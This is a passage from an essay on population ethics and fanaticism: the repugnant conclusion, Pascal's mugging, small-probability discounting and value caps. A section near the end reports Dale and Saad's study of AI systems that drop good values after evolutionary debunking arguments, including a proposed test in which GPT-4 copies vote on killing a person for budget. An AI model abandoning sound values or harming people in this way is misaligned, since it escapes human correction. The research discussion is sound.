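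Beckstead and Thomas extend the objection to theories without a ceiling. Suppose there is some chance that a certain number of people exist in another galaxy. One plan would create the same number of people here, but only in a far less likely case where the other galaxy is empty. Another plan would create a trillion times as many people here, but only if the distant people exist. Counting both galaxies, the first plan slightly raises the chance that the original number of people exist, while the second keeps that chance the same but vastly increases the number of people who would exist. A timid theory must deny, in some cases like this, that the second plan is better. Yet if we count only the people each plan would create, the second offers a trillion times as many lives with more than a trillion times the probability. The objection has less force for anyone who thinks distant lives should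 count for less, though Beckstead and Thomas think a similar problem arises with people nearby.

### Giving up transitivity again

Temkin and Rachels' answer to the population argument also applies here. It lets us accept every swap and still judge the first ticket better than the last. It also has the same drawback, since the devil could charge a fee for every swap and another for returning the original ticket.

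Weakening transitivity to acyclicity, which rules out only circles of strict improvement, doesn't help much. It would allow the first and last tickets to be equally good, or impossible to compare. But anyone who thinks that each swap is an improvement and that the first ticket is better than the last still has a circle that acyclicity forbids. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they concede that a reader might reasonably become more willing to, since they find new problems for recklessness and timidity but none for giving it up.

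### The two chains compared

The steps in Huemer's argument lead to more people with less welfare each, and the devil's swaps lead to more years of life at a lower probability. In both cases, every step looks like an improvement, but the end result looks much worse than the starting point. Accepting world Z is like taking all 50,000 swaps, and rejecting benign addition is like refusing one of them.

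The devil's chain is harder to explain by vagueness. Parfit could suggest that comparisons between very different lives are imprecise because nobody has an exact scale for how good a life is. Probability has an exact scale, and Beckstead and Thomas point out that it has no natural boundary between high and low. Their chain also doesn't assume that creating a happy person makes the world better, which many critics of the total view deny.

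Avoiding the repugnant conclusion does not solve the problem of tiny probabilities of huge outcomes. A critical-level view can avoid the repugnant conclusion, but each extra life at a given level above the threshold still adds the same amount of value. Combined with expected value, the view is therefore reckless about creating such lives. Ng's compromise between total and average welfare is instead timid about adding people. In Arrhenius's example, the number that multiplies average welfare can never exceed 10, so adding more people at any fixed level of welfare eventually adds almost no value.

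### Pascal's mugging

The devil's tickets come with stated probabilities. In real life, people have to judge for themselves how likely an extravagant offer is to be genuine, and many will say the chance is too low to matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, questioned that reply in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth betting on.

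In the post, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each raised to the power of the one above it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, yet it takes only a few symbols to write. A common way to formalise Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, sets a hypothesis's initial probability by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra binary digit halves the probability. Adding one more arrow lengthens the program only slightly, so the threat's probability falls by a far smaller factor than the number of victims grows.

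Yudkowsky expected a person to laugh and walk away. He worried about an AI that did the calculation, because tiny differences between tiny probabilities would then determine everything it did. Some readers replied that the stranger might just as easily kill the people after getting the money. That answer works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly, and another reader objected that people keep their word more often than chance. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution and asked philosophers for one.

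Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance. The mugger raises the promise to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal thinks that much less likely, since he doubts the man has so much money. The mugger then claims he can use magic to produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he would keep any promise he might make, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The expected return is 100 happy days, more than the one Pascal would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

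Pascal's first answer was sound because he lowered the probability as the promised reward grew. If he made a mistake, it was settling on one probability before hearing the offer, which let the mugger choose a reward large enough to outweigh the low probability.

Pascal is safe from every such offer only if his probabilities fall at least as fast as the promises rise. Let p(N) be the probability that the mugger delivers N happy days. The expected gain is N × p(N), so Pascal can refuse every offer only if p(N) is never more than 1/N. If the probabilities fall more slowly than the promises rise, the mugger can succeed by raising the promise. Suppose Pascal gives a promise of 10^16 days a probability of 1 in 10^17, and divides the probability by only ten each time the promise grows a hundredfold. The first offer is worth a tenth of a day, so he refuses it. But a promise of 10^18 days is worth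 one day, and a promise of 10^20 days is worth ten.

Probabilities that fall fast enough cause a different problem, which Yudkowsky described in 2013 in *Pascal's Muggle*. If a stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars, the rule requires giving his claim a probability of roughly 1 in 10^(10^100) or less. Suppose the stranger then snaps his fingers and conjures up a giant silhouette. This might be a trillion times more likely if he has the powers than if he does not, which would make his claim about a trillion times more probable. That increase is far too small to offset such a low starting probability, so the person must go on treating the offer as a fraud, whatever the stranger does.

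*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* nevertheless defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. It accepts that this would not end recklessness altogether, since falling probabilities can still favour some long shots. The approach also cannot help with the devil's tickets, because the story fixes their probabilities. *Against being fanatical* suggests maximising expected value "except when there is pascal's mugging". That requires a way to tell when a gamble has become a mugging, and none of the devil's 50,000 small steps is an obvious place to draw the line.

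### A real risk estimate

Physicists have had to make this kind of calculation for real experiments. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls a dispute around 2000 over experiments that smash heavy atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Theoretical arguments indicated that this was very unlikely. Physicists also looked to the Moon for evidence, since cosmic rays have caused similar collisions there for billions of years without destroying it.

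Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the risk. The limits depended on their assumptions, and they wrote that even the limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent calculated that a 1 in 50,000 risk of killing everyone alive, about six billion people, amounts to around 100,000 expected deaths. Counting future people who would never be born, he put the loss at very roughly 10 trillion lives.

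In his original critique, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) compared the limits with the rules for radiation hazards. He found that equal caution would require a risk no higher than about 1 in 10^15 per year, even if future generations were given no weight. Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring wording after his criticism, and their revised limits were ten times lower.

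Kent's figures are upper limits too, and he stresses that the true risk may be zero. But a limit as low as 1 in 10^15 is hard to establish by argument alone, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is usually much greater.

In the 2026 paper, Kent uses the same multiplication to argue for research. He gives a 1 percent chance that measurements beyond those quantum theory allows will make computers much more powerful in the medium term, which would transform AI. He argues that even a chance a thousand times smaller would justify research, unless the problem of Pascal's mugging means the impact should count for far less. Before anyone relies on such products of probability and impact, he wants a lower limit on the probability, an upper limit on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses whose products are as large or larger. The collider dispute met neither of the first two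 conditions. The physicists had only an upper limit on the probability, and the expected loss changed by a factor of about 100 million depending on whether future people counted.

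## The view that general principles should overrule judgments about cases

In both the population argument and the devil's bargain, a judgment about an extreme case conflicts with principles that seem safe in smaller cases. One repair rule is to keep the principles and give up the judgment. Its supporters argue that people have strong reasons to distrust their judgments about extreme cases and weaker reasons to distrust the principles.

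### Numbers beyond intuition

In *Weighing Lives*, Broome (2004) compares ethics to building bridges. People who crossed streams on logs could judge a log by eye because they had long experience of wood. Once builders began to span wide rivers with steel and concrete, they could no longer trust their eyes and had to calculate. The cables of a suspension bridge still look too thin to hold it up. Broome thinks moral intuition has the same limits. People develop it by dealing with the few others they meet, but modern societies make decisions that affect millions or billions. Since even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, Broome concludes that they need a theory to think about such numbers.

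Pummer calls people who reason this way "large number sceptics". Pummer disagrees with them, but restates their argument about torture and hangnails in three lines:

1. We cannot imagine very large numbers in the way the comparison requires.
2. Our intuitions about the comparison are reliable only if we can imagine such numbers.
3. So our intuitions about the comparison are not reliable.

The sceptics can still accept simpler claims about large numbers. For example, they can agree that 7 billion hangnail pains are worse than 100,000, because more of the same pain is worse, and nobody has to picture either number to see this. Torture and hangnails are harder to compare because they differ in intensity as well as number. Someone might appreciate the full difference in intensity but picture only a few hundred years of hangnail pain instead of billions, which would make the torture seem worse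 by comparison than it is.

Pummer replies that the judgment stays just as firm as the number of hangnails grows within the range people can imagine. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also finds the sceptics' arguments unconvincing. But even if the sceptics are right, they have shown only that the judgment is weak evidence. They still need a reason to trust the principles more.

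### Which intuitions to trust

*Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer, 2008) offers such a reason. Huemer believes that there are objective moral facts and that all moral knowledge rests on intuitions, meaning how things seem to people before they reason about them. Philosophers who start from intuitions usually end up close to common sense, because they look for the smallest changes that would make their intuitions consistent. Huemer thinks they should first ask where each intuition comes from. Moral sceptics have pointed to four sources of distortion, and Huemer has a rule for dealing with each.

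| Source of distortion | Example | Huemer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details | People condemn someone who lets a child drown in a nearby pond, but not someone who gives nothing to famine relief, perhaps only because the drowning child's suffering is more conspicuous | Rely on many intuitions that fit together, not on a single one |
| Culture | Most people in Western countries find polygamy wrong, but one survey found 1,045 societies that practised it and only 186 that did not | Set aside intuitions that are not widely shared or that flatter one's own society |
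| Evolution | Duties to one's own children seem much stronger than duties to strangers | Distrust intuitions that favour behaviour likely to spread one's genes |
| Self-interest and emotion | People who enjoy meat have a motive to think that animals' interests don't matter | Distrust intuitions that favour oneself |

The philosopher Sharon Street objected that if most moral judgments are contaminated, people cannot correct them by checking them against each other. Huemer answers with an example of six witnesses to a robbery. Two who have never spoken to each other report the same licence plate, while the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the plate that two reported is almost certainly right. If witnesses guessed at random, the chance that two of the six would name the same wrong plate is about 1 in 145 million. This reasoning works only if the witnesses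 are independent, and intuitions that agree because evolution produced them all are more like witnesses who have talked to each other.

Huemer argues that these distortions affect judgments about particular cases more than judgments about abstract principles. For example, few people feel strongly about whether the value of two lives is the sum of their separate values. Our ancestors are unlikely to have evolved a view on the question, and cultures rarely teach one.

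Abstract principles can also mislead, because people judge them by typical cases and forget unusual ones. For example, the principle that an effect would not have happened without its cause seems right, but it fails if two assassins fire at the same man and the first bullet to arrive kills him. That shot caused his death, but without it the other bullet would have killed him a moment later. Philosophers have found many such exceptions to principles that once seemed obvious, so Huemer thinks most generalisations deserve some suspicion even before anyone finds an exception.

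Huemer most trusts "formal" intuitions, which limit how evaluations can fit together without implying that anything is good or bad. Examples are transitivity and the principle that two situations cannot differ morally if they are otherwise exactly alike. Huemer thinks people accept transitivity because they understand what "better than" means, rather than because they have checked typical cases. As evidence, he points to how people react to apparent exceptions. After hearing about the assassins, people give up the principle about causes. But when Rachels described a chain leading from a year of ecstasy to millions of years of barely noticeable pleasure, in which every step seemed an improvement and the end seemed no better than the start, many people called it a paradox.

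### Fitting a curve to unreliable data

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, bases a similar rule on statistics. A scientist can always draw a curve through every point in a set of measurements. Such a curve usually predicts new measurements badly, because it fits the errors in the old ones. A simpler curve that misses a few points often does better. The less accurate the measurements are, the more misses the scientist should tolerate. If the measurements were perfect, a single miss would rule out a curve. If the instrument always read 6, the scientist would have to rely entirely on prior beliefs about which curves are likely.

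Beckstead says the same reasoning applies literally to ethics. Intuitions are the measurements, moral theories are the curves, and biases are the sources of error. The less reliable people think intuitions are, the more they should rely on how plausible each theory was to begin with, which may depend on its simplicity.

An invented example shows how much reliability matters. Suppose someone initially thinks a simple theory is ten times as likely to be true as a complex one. Five case judgments then contradict the simple theory and agree with the complex one. If each judgment is 90 percent reliable, it multiplies the odds in favour of the complex theory by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and all five multiply them by 9^5, or 59,049. The complex theory wins by about 5,900 to 1. If each judgment is only 55 percent reliable, it multiplies the odds by about 1.22, and all five multiply them by about 2.7. The simple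 theory stays ahead by about 3.7 to 1.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If a single bias could have produced all five judgments, so that they are either all right or all wrong, they count as only one. Even at 90 percent reliability, they would multiply the odds by 9 instead of 59,049, and the simple theory would stay ahead by 10 to 9. Beckstead compares this to a compass with a fixed error, which gives the wrong direction however many times someone reads it. Philosophers can easily invent more versions of the choice between torture and hangnails, but the extra versions add almost no evidence if people misjudge them all for the same reason.

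Beckstead gives three reasons to expect large, shared errors. People in the past, including great philosophers, were confident about moral views that now seem appalling. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. Psychologists have found many biases, and moral biases are especially hard to detect because there is no agreed answer to check against. Impossibility theorems like those of Arrhenius show that philosophers have been very confident of judgments that cannot all be true.

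Beckstead still thinks that some counterexamples are strong enough to justify rejecting a theory. Parfit imagined a hell in which everyone suffers terribly, and a second hell with the same people plus many others who suffer slightly less. A theory that ranks populations by average welfare implies that the second hell is better. Beckstead counts this as very strong evidence against the theory. Its supporters never intended this result and had not considered such cases, and almost everyone is confident that adding miserable people makes things worse.

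The curve-fitting argument gives less support to principles than it appears to. Beckstead also treats intuitions about principles as data, and he thinks these intuitions and judgments about cases are both less reliable than most people believe. So the argument favours theories that seemed likely from the start, even if they give up some attractive principles. No one can measure starting odds of 10 to 1 or a reliability of 55 percent. Temkin, who supervised Beckstead's dissertation, doubts that simplicity is a good guide in ethics.

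### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Huemer uses the rule to defend the repugnant conclusion. In Huemer's three worlds, A contains a million very happy people and Z contains 100 million people whose lives are barely worth living. Huemer lists five signs that an intuition needs revising:

- It conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions.
- A known kind of bias or mistake could explain it.
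- More than one independent argument counts against it.
- It has little support from other intuitions or from theory.
- A natural theory explains why the opposite would be true.

Huemer argues that the judgment that A is better than Z shows all five. One possible bias is that people imagine living in each world and ask which they would prefer. They would choose A, but their choice reflects only how happy each person is and ignores how many people get to live, which is what the dispute is about.

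Huemer also supports benign addition, the step from A to A+, with the more general principle that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest. Both the original people and the newcomers would prefer A+ to A. Huemer then suggests that a world's welfare should be judged by its total alone. On this view, a billion people with slightly good lives are better than a million people whose lives are each a hundred times as good.

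Other researchers have taken a more modest position. In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists, including Broome and Beckstead, published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Signatories did not have to believe the conclusion, but they could no longer treat the judgment against it as enough to rule out a theory, which is how the quality condition in Arrhenius's simplest theorem uses it.

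### Accepting fanaticism

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) draws a stranger conclusion from the rule. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 to give. One charity would certainly use it to save a person from malaria. Another would use it for research on an exotic form of matter that might one day run infinitely many happy artificial minds. Even if the chance of success were 1 in 10^100, expected value would favour the research. Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson says he shares that intuition, but he gives it little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents judged an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm to be no worse than a safe one.

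Wilkinson also answers the argument that people have good reason to ignore long-shot bets because nobody lives long enough to repeat them until one succeeds. He grants that this matters when people choose for their own benefit. But how well the world goes depends on the decisions of a vast number of people, and if they all took such bets, some would eventually succeed.

Wilkinson also offers arguments for fanaticism, because showing that the evidence against it is weak does not support it. One is a chain of small trades like the devil's, but he admits that having to reject one of its steps might seem only a minor drawback of denying fanaticism. He relies more on a principle he calls scale independence. Under this principle, if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number.

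Scale independence causes trouble for opponents of fanaticism. Suppose someone thinks that saving one life for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose also that saving a life gives a person forty more years, or about 21 million minutes. Under scale independence, dividing every payoff by a million preserves the ranking, so 21 extra minutes of life for certain are at least as good as a one-in-a-trillion chance of any finite benefit. Dividing further gives the same result for a single second. If that person also thinks larger probabilities can justify a sacrifice, then at some point a tiny increase in probability must suddenly make enormous benefits count. Theories with a ceiling on value avoid this result only by violating scale independence.

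Yudkowsky (2008) states this view bluntly in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. He cites surveys in which people offer the same amount to save 5,000 lives as 50,000, and draws the lesson "shut up and multiply". He had earlier asked readers to choose between torturing one person for fifty years and putting a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eyes of 3↑↑↑3 people, and he thinks the torture is the lesser evil. But he was uneasy about following the rule in Pascal's mugging, and let his judgment about that case count against the calculation.

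### Whether principles also depend on ordinary cases

Critics can apply the sceptics' argument to the principles too. Benign addition may seem right because people imagine something like a couple having a happy child without making anyone worse off, but nobody has experience of adding 99 million people to a world. If intuitions about ordinary life are a poor guide to vast populations, a principle that appeals to people because it fits ordinary life may also fail for vast populations. Huemer's warning about typical cases supports this objection, since people easily overlook extreme cases when they first consider a principle.

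Broome's analogy with bridges has a similar limitation. Engineers know that their theory works for large structures because the bridges stay up. Broome points out that moral theories face no such test, since people can recognise a moral mistake only by using more theory. He takes this as a reason to develop theories with great care, but it also means that nobody can check whether a moral theory that works for small numbers still works for large ones.

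Huemer answers that some principles do not depend on typical cases. If transitivity follows from what "better than" means, it holds at every scale. A defender of the other principles can also ask the critic to explain what changes as the numbers grow. If adding happy people while benefiting everyone else makes a town of a thousand better, it is hard to see why the same change would make a world of ten billion worse.

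The first answer is convincing for transitivity, but transitivity alone does not imply the repugnant conclusion. Huemer's list of formal intuitions also includes a principle that resembles benign addition: adding something valuable makes a situation better if it creates nothing bad and takes nothing good away. This principle applies to the move from A to A+ only if lives barely worth living add value to the world and the resulting inequality is not bad. Defenders of a critical level deny the first condition, and some egalitarians deny the second. Huemer concedes that formal intuitions cannot produce an ethical theory by themselves. They give us a reason to keep transitivity, which Temkin and Rachels would abandon, but they don't settle whether to accept Z or reject benign addition.

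The rule also doesn't resolve conflicts between principles. As the example of Ann and Ben's tickets showed, anyone who keeps the principles that support fanaticism must give up the principle that a gamble cannot be better than all of its possible outcomes.

Beckstead is also cautious about applying a single theory everywhere. He compares moral theories to software, which is most likely to fail when people use it for a new purpose, give it extreme inputs or patch it without understanding the original fault. All three conditions apply to theories about vast populations and tiny probabilities. He does not recommend returning to intuition, because the paradoxes show that people's intuitions are inconsistent. Until someone finds a better theory, he would maximise expected value where the results are plausible and generally ignore far-fetched chances of enormous or infinite value.

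### AI systems that revise their values

If developers accept the rule, they may want AI systems to discount human judgments that come from unreliable sources. Dale and Saad (2024) examine how this could go wrong in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. An evolutionary debunking argument claims that natural selection gave people certain values whether or not those values are correct, and that people therefore have no good reason to hold them. Dale and Saad compare this to discovering that a pill caused your belief about where baobab trees grow. The belief might still be true, but you would no longer have a reason to hold it.

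Some of these arguments target only certain values. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines the case for egoism but not for impartial concern for everyone. Other arguments target all moral values. If one of those succeeded, developers would have no trustworthy human values to give an AI. Telling the AI to follow "the true moral theory" would not solve the problem, because choosing that goal is itself a value judgment.

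Dale and Saad doubt that developers could keep such arguments away from a capable AI, since it could find them online or work them out for itself. Training it to respond well is also difficult. An AI that learns by imitating people needs good examples to copy, but experts disagree about which debunking arguments succeed. It might also learn the wrong lesson. If developers teach it to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice stems from tribal instincts, it might also reject the special importance of friends and family, since people's concern for them may have similar origins.

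Dale and Saad conclude that AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little, while leaving humans able to correct them. Humans can often correct an AI later if it keeps a mistaken value, but an AI that abandons a good value could cause a catastrophe.

Dale and Saad propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. As a simple test, they suggest setting up three copies of GPT-4 as a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would give them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an untrustworthy evolutionary origin. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person they believed to be real in return for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would block the killing. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this approach is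 less suitable when doing nothing is dangerous, as it can be when driving on a motorway.

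## The view that judgments about cases should limit the principles

Another way to resolve the inconsistency is to keep firm judgments about cases and restrict any principle that contradicts them. Supporters of this view need a reason to trust such judgments at scales nobody can picture, and they need theories consistent with those judgments.

### Extrapolating from what people can imagine

Pummer defends the judgment that no number of minute-long hangnail pains is worse than two years of torture. He grants the large number sceptics that people cannot imagine billions of such pains. But he argues that if someone with a better imagination would still judge the torture worse, the rest of us have a reason to believe it.

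Pummer estimates that answer from quantities people can imagine. A year holds about 525,000 minutes, and most people have some idea of what a year of very mild hangnail pain would be like. They can also picture 16 people each having such a year, and a football fan who knows a full stadium can perhaps picture tens of thousands. Many people judge two years of the worst torture imaginable to be worse than 4 years of hangnail pain, and also worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of it. They are as sure at 128 years as at 4. Pummer argues that if some larger quantity would change their minds, their confidence should fall as the quantity gets closer to it. Since it doesn't, a better imagination would probably not change their verdict.

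These comparisons give each sufferer a year of pain, whereas the original case gives each person one minute. Pummer replies that the difference doesn't matter, because anyone who judges the torture worse when each sufferer has a year of hangnail pain should find that judgment at least as plausible when each has only a minute.

Some people say their confidence does fall. Pummer suspects that some of them are noticing only that more pain is always worse, which can be true even if the total never becomes as bad as the torture. He doubts that many people lose confidence in the similar claim that preventing the torture and murder of a child is better than giving any number of people one lick of a lollipop each. But he doesn't insist that everyone must react this way, and his argument gives a reason only to people whose confidence stays level.

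### Two trends that point in opposite directions

Pummer also considers an extrapolation that supports the other side. Ten thousand hangnail pains, about a week's worth, might seem worse than one second of torture. If so, 20,000 might seem worse than two seconds, and so on. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so at the same ratio about 630 billion hangnail pains, or 1.2 million years of them, would be worse than the two years of torture.

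He rejects this argument because people lose their confidence when the example is scaled up. Once the torture lasts for minutes, hours or days, many people find it unclear or implausible that any number of hangnails would be worse. The sceptics cannot explain this by saying that the numbers are too large to imagine, because one minute of torture corresponds to 600,000 hangnail pains, which is little more than a year's worth.

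The same person can therefore make two sets of sincere judgments that support opposite answers. A model trained only on comparisons with a few seconds of torture could fit them all by simple addition, and would predict that enough hangnails outweigh two years of torture. If it were trained only on comparisons with two years of torture, it would predict that no number of hangnails is enough. A model's answer about a trillion hangnails may depend on which small cases its trainers happened to include.

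Pummer's reply is good evidence that simple addition misdescribes these people's judgments, but weaker evidence about how they would judge much larger numbers. If 1.2 million years were the turning point and confidence fell in proportion to the number of years, going from 4 years to 128 would cover only about a hundredth of 1 percent of the distance, and nobody would notice the change. If confidence instead fell a little with each doubling, the same range would cover 5 of about 18 doublings, and going up to a stadium of 50,000 people would cover almost 14. Pummer's argument depends on something like the second pattern. Confidence would also stay level if people barely registered the difference between 4 and 128 years.

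Mogensen considers the psychological evidence that sceptics cite, including the limits of the brain's basic number systems and the finding that single victims move people more than groups do. He concludes that none of it makes the case for scepticism. Pummer makes the weaker claim that the sceptics have not defeated the judgment about torture, and he leaves open whether the arguments on the other side are stronger.

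### Limits on aggregation

The most direct way to protect the judgment about torture is to limit when harms add up. Temkin thinks it is sometimes right to trade the seriousness of a harm against the number of people who suffer it, and sometimes wrong even when the number is vast. His view fits both of Pummer's series, since a week of hangnail pain can outweigh a second of torture, but no amount of hangnail pain can outweigh two years of torture.

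The chain of ever milder and longer pains shows what we must give up to hold this view. Neighbouring pains on the chain are similar enough to trade against each other, but the pains at the two ends are not. Temkin gives up transitivity. Anyone who keeps it must say that at some step a slightly milder pain cannot outweigh the one before, however long the milder pain lasts.

Limits on aggregation also conflict with what seems best for each individual. Some theories avoid the repugnant conclusion by holding that some number of great lives is better than any number of mediocre ones. The philosopher Jacob Nebel argues against these theories, starting from the plausible claim that a guaranteed mediocre life is better for a person than a sufficiently small chance of a great one (described in Barrington 2022, *Deontological decision theory*).

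Suppose a guaranteed mediocre life is better for a person than a one-in-a-million chance of a great life and otherwise never being born. Then a guaranteed mediocre life is better for each of a trillion possible people than a lottery that gives a million of them great lives and leaves the rest unborn. If an option that is better for everyone is better overall, a trillion mediocre lives are better than the lottery. The lottery always produces exactly a million great lives, so a trillion mediocre lives are better than a million great ones. The same reasoning works for any number of great lives.

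The philosopher Petra Kosonen has replied that if tiny probabilities count as zero, the claim about one person can be true while the conclusion about populations is false. A one-in-a-million chance is then worth nothing to each person, but the lottery keeps its value when we judge it as a whole, because the million great lives are certain.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Kosonen's reply relies on a rule that others have defended as an answer to fanaticism. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues from the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, where people who maximise expected value will very probably end up "poor and on death's door". He calls the rule Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it for the St Petersburg game in 1714, according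 to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. The rule answers Bostrom's mugger because a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion counts as zero, whatever he promises.

It is difficult to specify what should fall below the threshold. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. Suppose the largest prize is $9,998, so that there are 10,000 equally likely results, and the threshold is 1 in 1,000. Only one result loses money, and the average prize is about $5,000. But each result has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a rule that ignores every result below the threshold ignores them all and gives the game no positive value.

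Pruss is sympathetic to the rule and presents the game as a reason to amend it. One possible amendment is to rank the results from worst to best and ignore only the extremes. In this game, that would remove the ten worst and ten best results and leave the average unchanged.

This amendment does not help when a person faces the same small risk many times. Suppose a seatbelt saves a driver's life on one trip in 10 million, and the threshold is one in a million. On any single trip, the driver should ignore the risk and leave the belt off if it is at all uncomfortable. Over 50,000 trips, though, the chance that the belt saves the driver's life is about 1 in 200. The driver therefore has reason to wear the belt when deciding about all the trips at once, but not when deciding about each trip separately.

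A defender of this view can answer that people should judge the habit of wearing a seatbelt as a whole. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that the habit makes sense as a way to reduce overall risk, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit. The defender then has to say which choices should be judged together. If the choices of everyone who will ever live count as one policy, some of their unlikely gambles will succeed, as Wilkinson argues in defending fanaticism.

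Barrington points out another problem. Someone who treats a possibility as having zero probability will refuse every bet on it, even one that costs a penny and pays a fortune.

A low threshold also gives little protection against a chain of small trades. In the devil's bargain, suppose a person has a threshold of one in a million and otherwise maximises expected years. That person accepts 13,808 swaps before refusing one, and by then is almost certain to die that night. A threshold high enough to stop the trades early would also rule out many sensible precautions.

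Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends rounding very small probabilities down to zero without relying on a fixed cutoff. Evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and in some of these cases people have good reason to treat the probability as zero. This argument fits the case of a stranger who claims magic powers better than it fits the case of the devil's tickets, because the tickets' probabilities are stated exactly.

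### Making an exception on purpose

*Against being fanatical*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, defends the blunter solution of making an exception for cases like Pascal's mugging. It justifies the exception by reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's name for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together.

The argument is that nobody gives simplicity unlimited weight. A theory with only one or two axioms would be simpler than utilitarianism, which needs several, but almost nobody would accept it if it contradicted many more of our judgments about cases. So enough case judgments can outweigh some simplicity, and a few can do so if they matter enough. For example, we would reject a theory that permitted torturing babies for fun, even if it matched all our other judgments. The argument also draws on existing theories as precedents,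 such as threshold deontology, under which people should follow moral rules until the consequences of doing so become bad enough.

Beckstead used the same comparison with curve fitting to argue for distrusting intuitions, and the post cites his chapter as similar work that does not go as far. Beckstead and the post differ over how much error to expect in the judgments. In the earlier example, a simple theory began ten times as likely to be true as a complex one. A single judgment can reverse those odds only if it is more than about 91 percent reliable. Someone might be that sure of their judgment about handing a wallet to a self-declared wizard, but Wilkinson, who thinks people handle small probabilities badly, would not be.

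The post leaves open how much weight simplicity deserves. One commenter complained that the proposal had no mathematical formulation, and asked for an example of a decision that the curve fitting would change. The author replied that the answer would depend on the weights, which the post had deliberately not fixed. The author also doesn't expect the exceptions to change much about charitable giving, because only probabilities far lower than those in most long-shot projects would count as muggings.

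### Capping value

A ceiling on value can stop the devil's trades much earlier than a low threshold does. Suppose the value of n years of happy life is n/(n + 100), which rises with every extra year but never reaches 1.

| Swaps made | Years on the ticket | Value of those years | Chance that it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0909 | 0.9990 | 0.0908 |
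| 2 | 100 | 0.5000 | 0.9980 | 0.4990 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9091 | 0.9970 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9901 | 0.9960 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9950 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9940 | 0.9939 |

Someone with these values accepts five swaps and refuses the sixth, ending with a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 happy years. That seems sensible. The person keeps transitivity and expected value, and gives up only the idea that a vastly longer life must be worth a slightly larger risk.

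The ceiling looks less sensible when the years belong to different people, as Beckstead and Thomas's example of distant civilisations showed. By the same formula, ten years of happy life are worth 0.0909 if nobody else has any. If other people already have 100,000 years between them, the same ten years are worth about 1/900,000 as much. In many theories that avoid the repugnant conclusion, the value of someone's happy years depends on other people in a similar way.

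### The weight of everyone else

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, study how theories behave when most people will exist regardless of what we choose. They call a theory additive if each life contributes to the total independently of the others, as in the total view and critical-level views. The average view and Ng's compromise between total and average welfare are not additive.

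Adding people whose lives are the same either way can reverse how averaging ranks two worlds. Huemer's world A contains a million people at welfare level 100, and his world Z contains 100 million people at level 3. Averaging ranks A far above Z. But if 50 million other people with neutral lives exist either way, the average is about 1.96 with A and exactly 2 with Z, so averaging ranks Z above A.

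This happens because of a simple formula. If a background population has average welfare c, adding a group X changes the overall average by

(average welfare of X − c) × size of X ÷ (size of X + size of background).

When the background is enormous, the denominator is almost the same for every group we might add. The ranking then depends only on the numerator, which is the score a critical-level view with its threshold at c would give the group. Tarsney and Thomas prove that averaging and compromises like Ng's approach such a view as the background grows, and that several egalitarian theories approach additive theories that give extra weight to the worse off.

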